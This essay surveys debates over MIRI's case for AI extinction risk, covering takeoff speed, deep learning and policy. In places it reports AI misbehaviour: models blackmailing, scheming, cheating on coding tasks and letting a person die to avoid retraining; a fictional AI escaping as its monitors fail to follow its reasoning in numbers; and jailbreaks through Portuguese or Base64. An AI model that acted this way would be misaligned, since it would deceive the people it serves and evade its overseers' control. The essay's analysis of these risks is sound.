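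Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that he remembered the old argument differently from Collier. As he recalled, the problem was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them. Yudkowsky's writings from 2006 to 2008 support Harms. The story of the fire and the argument about smiley faces are both about choosing the wrong goal at the start, and neither depends on the goal changing later. Omohundro had even predicted that a self-improving machine would protect its goal.

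But Harms also confirmed that some of the reasoning had changed. He quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky that the book puts little emphasis on an older worry, that engineers would get most human values right but leave something out, so that an AI might care about love and fun but not music or freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects training to produce preferences that look roughly right on the training examples but that a powerful AI could best satisfy by doing something people never wanted.

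This newer worry fits trained systems better, and some evidence supports it. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, summaries got worse when training pushed too hard for high scores. The worry also resembles what Yudkowsky told Hibbard about smiles in 2006, so he now emphasizes one of his old arguments more and another less.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier wrote in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that it depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from below human ability to far above it, and that they barely defend the idea. Harms replied that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that its main argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, can't improve itself much until after it has taken control of the world. Harms also quoted a passage about how the story could have involved thousands of superhuman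 AIs instead of one.

In the comments on Harms's post, Collier withdrew her strongest wording and accepted that she should have distinguished more carefully between an intelligence explosion and other kinds of jump. She still thought the story needed a sharp break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable works out how to escape when the company that makes it leaves it to think for sixteen hours one night.

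Other readers objected that Sable's thoughts were not new. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable is the first to find a plan that works. Sable mostly reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. As its way of thinking changes, the company's monitors stop detecting dangerous ideas. The book compares this to real chatbots that companies trained in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals.

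Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid. People may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but if they detect the asteroid late, they still get only one attempt. Similarly, gradual progress would let researchers learn from weaker AIs, but there would still be a first AI that could take over the world if it tried.

He is right that slow progress doesn't remove this first test. Collier answered that whether an AI can take over the world depends on how people and other AIs respond, and on practical work such as manufacturing a biological weapon, which may require slow experiments. She therefore saw no fixed level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to do it. The biologists she had consulted were very sceptical that an AI could skip those experiments. If she is right, AIs could be dangerous but beatable for a long time, and people would learn from systems much closer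 to the first one that could take over.

Neither argument settles how well lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. The book's argument holds only if they carry over badly, whether progress is fast or slow. The failures in Portuguese and Base64 are evidence that some safety training doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs, but researchers discovered the fault in time to work on it.

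### "Never a crux"

Duncan Sabien, another MIRI employee, answered a similar criticism in late 2025. He wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux", meaning that changing one's mind about it would not change the conclusion. He stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky, but said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build general intelligence. According to Sabien, the old claim was that an AI would be very hard to make safe even if engineers understood every part of it, and deep learning made the problem worse because engineers don't understand every part of the systems it produces.

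He compared it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. By this analogy, Yudkowsky could be wrong about the technology, as one might be about the middle of the game, and still be right about the outcome.

People can be confident about Stockfish because it has beaten strong players many times, in a game with fixed rules and a clear opponent. Superintelligence has no such record. The comparison also assumes that the AI will be humanity's opponent, which is much of what the critics dispute. Another participant replied that Sabien was defending the claim that AI will be hard to make safe, whereas the book makes the narrower claim that it will kill everyone.

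Sabien's description of Yudkowsky as agnostic is only partly right. Yudkowsky never ruled out neural networks, but he expected people to understand intelligence before they built it. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought larger transformers would go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

There is no good evidence that Yudkowsky ever put his hopes in symbolic AI. A contributor to an online forum wrote several times that Yudkowsky had favoured it over deep learning in a Facebook discussion, usually dated to around 2015 or 2016. In January 2026 the contributor looked up the old comments, reported having misremembered important details, and asked readers not to rely on the recollection. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that the systems people usually call GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.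 He first expected a carefully designed mind that learns, and later came to expect a trained network.

### Could anything count against the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay begins by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Barnett had already argued in 2023 that GPT-4 made value specification look easier. In the essay, he and his co-founders go further and compare the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. They complain that the two writers did not foresee language models, and that whenever new evidence seems to challenge the theory, the two writers say the theory allowed for it all along.

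They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change a brain only by changing genes, which hold far less information than the brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Training adjusts every weight directly, which they think is closer to how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too, and on this view an AI will likewise tend to adopt the values its training taught it.

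This is a strong objection to the ice-cream comparison, but it doesn't show that training reliably gives developers what they want. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, the training also adjusted the model's weights directly, and it still produced hostility that nobody had rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say fit their theory of "alien drives":

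- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a fictional scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Some chatbots encouraged delusions or suicide.

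Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, and that Hitler was human, so the list supports "human drives" at least as well. They add that most conversations with AI involve nothing like this, even though millions of people use it every day in situations its training never covered.

Whether the drives are alien or human matters less than either side suggests. One reader commented that a superintelligent human with selfish aims might be disastrous too. The list shows that developers sometimes get behaviour they did not want, but it can't show that a more capable AI would kill everyone.

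The essay's strongest objection is to the book's claim that a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

Unlike a colleague, a model has been trained with rewards for whatever looked generous, so the book is right that a model's friendly manner is weak evidence of what it wants. But the book's supporters then have to treat bad behaviour the same way. If a model blackmails an executive because its training text is full of stories about threatened machines, the blackmail is also weak evidence of what the model wants.

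The theory does make some testable predictions. Sabien said that MIRI had warned for years about deception, unplanned drives and AIs that exploit flaws in their goals, and that current models show all of these. In July 2026, after the essay came out, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. The incident fits MIRI's warning better than the essay's picture of rare and minor faults, though it was far from an attempt to take over the world. Incidents like this support the theory's prediction of trouble now but add little support for its prediction of extinction later.

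### What MIRI did

MIRI's work has changed much more than its conclusion about AI risk. Collier writes that when Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, he meant to build a superintelligence. His 2002 seed AI was a design for doing so. He then became more worried about the risks, and the institute changed its purpose in response.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took its present name after its 2012 conference, and in 2013 it reduced its public outreach to focus on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its technical agenda covered how to design reliable agents and how a machine could learn what to value. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces text explaining that early theoretical work would make safe systems easier to design later.

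Making this choice didn't necessarily mean expecting people to build general AI from mathematical theory. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, a participant explaining MIRI's work said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but that someone who cared about safety from the start would build something very different because they would want guarantees about how it behaved.

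The architecture belief can therefore mean that general intelligence needs a special design, or that *safe* general intelligence needs one. GPT-3 and its successors have largely refuted the first claim, but their success does not refute the second. If the second claim is true, their success is bad news, because people have found a way to build general intelligence without the design needed to make it safe.

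MIRI soon began to study learning systems directly. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, three researchers, would spend at least a year on a new programme about aligning advanced machine learning. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described eight research areas and said the institute would split its time about equally between the new work and the old. Slides that MIRI (2016) prepared for an August talk give two reasons for the new work: future AI might be substantially similar to the machine learning of the day, and AGI might arrive within 20 years.

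MIRI remained doubtful about those methods. In a donor appeal that year, it said it was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed approaches with a firmer theoretical basis than current machine learning. Another large research push followed in 2020 and 2021. A MIRI employee later called it the right bet at the time but said it had produced essentially nothing.

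In January 2024 the institute, which had begun with a plan to build superintelligence, changed direction again. It now campaigns to stop anyone from building such a system. MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but that ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) named public communication and policy as its new top priority and said it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt the most advanced AI work. By December, MIRI (2024) considered a catastrophe on the scale of extinction extremely likely without such an agreement.

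The policy proposals of Yudkowsky and Soares also reflect deep learning. They want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, which would together cost over $200,000. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a human-level mind might run on a desktop computer. A limit on specialised chips would have done little to prevent that, but it could work much better against companies that use tens of thousands of them to train a model.

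Collier thought the limit would be impossible to enforce and would wreck the world economy. Harms disputed this, saying that ordinary people don't own such chips and could go on using existing AI. Collier also argued that the proposal follows from specific beliefs about AI, such as that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can counter. Harms replied that the book's case does not depend on whether there will be one such AI or many.

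### Cases built on other premises

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes how other researchers revised or replaced the old argument. He took Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the standard version, in which a misaligned AI jumps suddenly from roughly human ability to superintelligence and probably causes a catastrophe. Some later writers, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, kept the worry about misaligned goals but dropped the sudden jump. They argued that people could also lose control of the future gradually, by handing more and more decisions to systems that don't share their values. Others worried instead about misuse, or about AI making war between great powers more likely.

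Adamczewski wanted people to say which of these arguments had persuaded them. Someone who became concerned because they expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and who no longer expects one, should check whether the new argument would have persuaded them on its own.

Richard Ngo rebuilt the argument about misaligned goals in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), with machine learning in mind. His version has four steps:

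1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These AIs will be agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. As a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

None of these steps requires that a programmer write the goal, that the machine learn language late, or that a small team have a secret insight. Ngo treated goals as something that training might produce, so in his argument, whether an AI will have large-scale goals depends on how people train it. He did not assume such goals from the start, which is what Karnofsky had accused Omohundro of doing.

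Laying the argument out in steps also makes its uncertainty easier to see. Suppose someone considers each step 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That would be an alarming risk, but far from the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Collier says that many safety researchers now hold a view of this kind. They expect several competing AIs that grow more capable over years, and they think work on current systems can help.

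### When is it fair to keep a conclusion?

People often have good reasons to keep a conclusion after they lose one of its premises. We can test this by removing the premise and seeing whether the argument still works. The argument that an AI would resist being switched off still holds without the belief that programmers would write its goals explicitly. But the prediction that a jump in AI capability would come without warning fails without the belief that AI would master language late.

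Replacing the lost premise with a new one calls for more care. Suppose that in 2008 someone thought there was an 80% chance that engineers would design the first general AI by hand and a 20% chance that they would train it. This person put the risk of catastrophe at 60% for a designed AI and 90% for a trained one. The overall risk was then:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

This person should raise the estimate from 66% to 90% on learning that general AI will come from training, but should have lowered it to 60% on learning that engineers would design it. The 66% is a weighted average of the other two figures, so they can't both be above it. Anyone who says that trained networks make the danger worse than they first estimated therefore has to accept that it would have been lower than that estimate if engineers had designed the AI.

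MIRI does reasonably well on this test, because its supporters objected to opaque systems before deep learning succeeded. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people who built an AI without understanding it would have no grounds to expect a good outcome. Similar points appear in the 2013 conversation and the 2016 appeal to donors, both of which predate GPT-3.

Proponents of the case for AI risk have dealt less well with evidence against their view. If an AI that developed with little exposure to people would have been more worrying, one that learned from human writing must be less so. It should also be less worrying that machines understood instructions while they were still weak, and that progress was slow enough for many rounds of testing. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that smooth progress would count somewhat against his view. But proponents have since become more confident in public, and the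 book barely explains how much these points reduced the danger or what outweighed them.

How confident people were matters, as well as whether their confidence rose or fell, because a person can be too sure of something that turns out to be true. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post about Yudkowsky's record, argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very sure of a fast takeoff. Writers who expected one had not yet answered many possible objections, and several people changed their minds when others later published those objections.

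This is also where Collier and her critics came closest to agreeing. She said she would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but not that it is certain to. In a reply to her, a critic who appears to be Harms agreed that the book does not prove disaster is certain, and said he would raise an eyebrow at any reader whom it brought to Yudkowsky's level of confidence. Collier thought the difference mattered for policy, because if disaster is certain, the only sensible policy is to make sure nobody builds superintelligence, but if it is only possible, people also have to compare the risks of different ways of going ahead.
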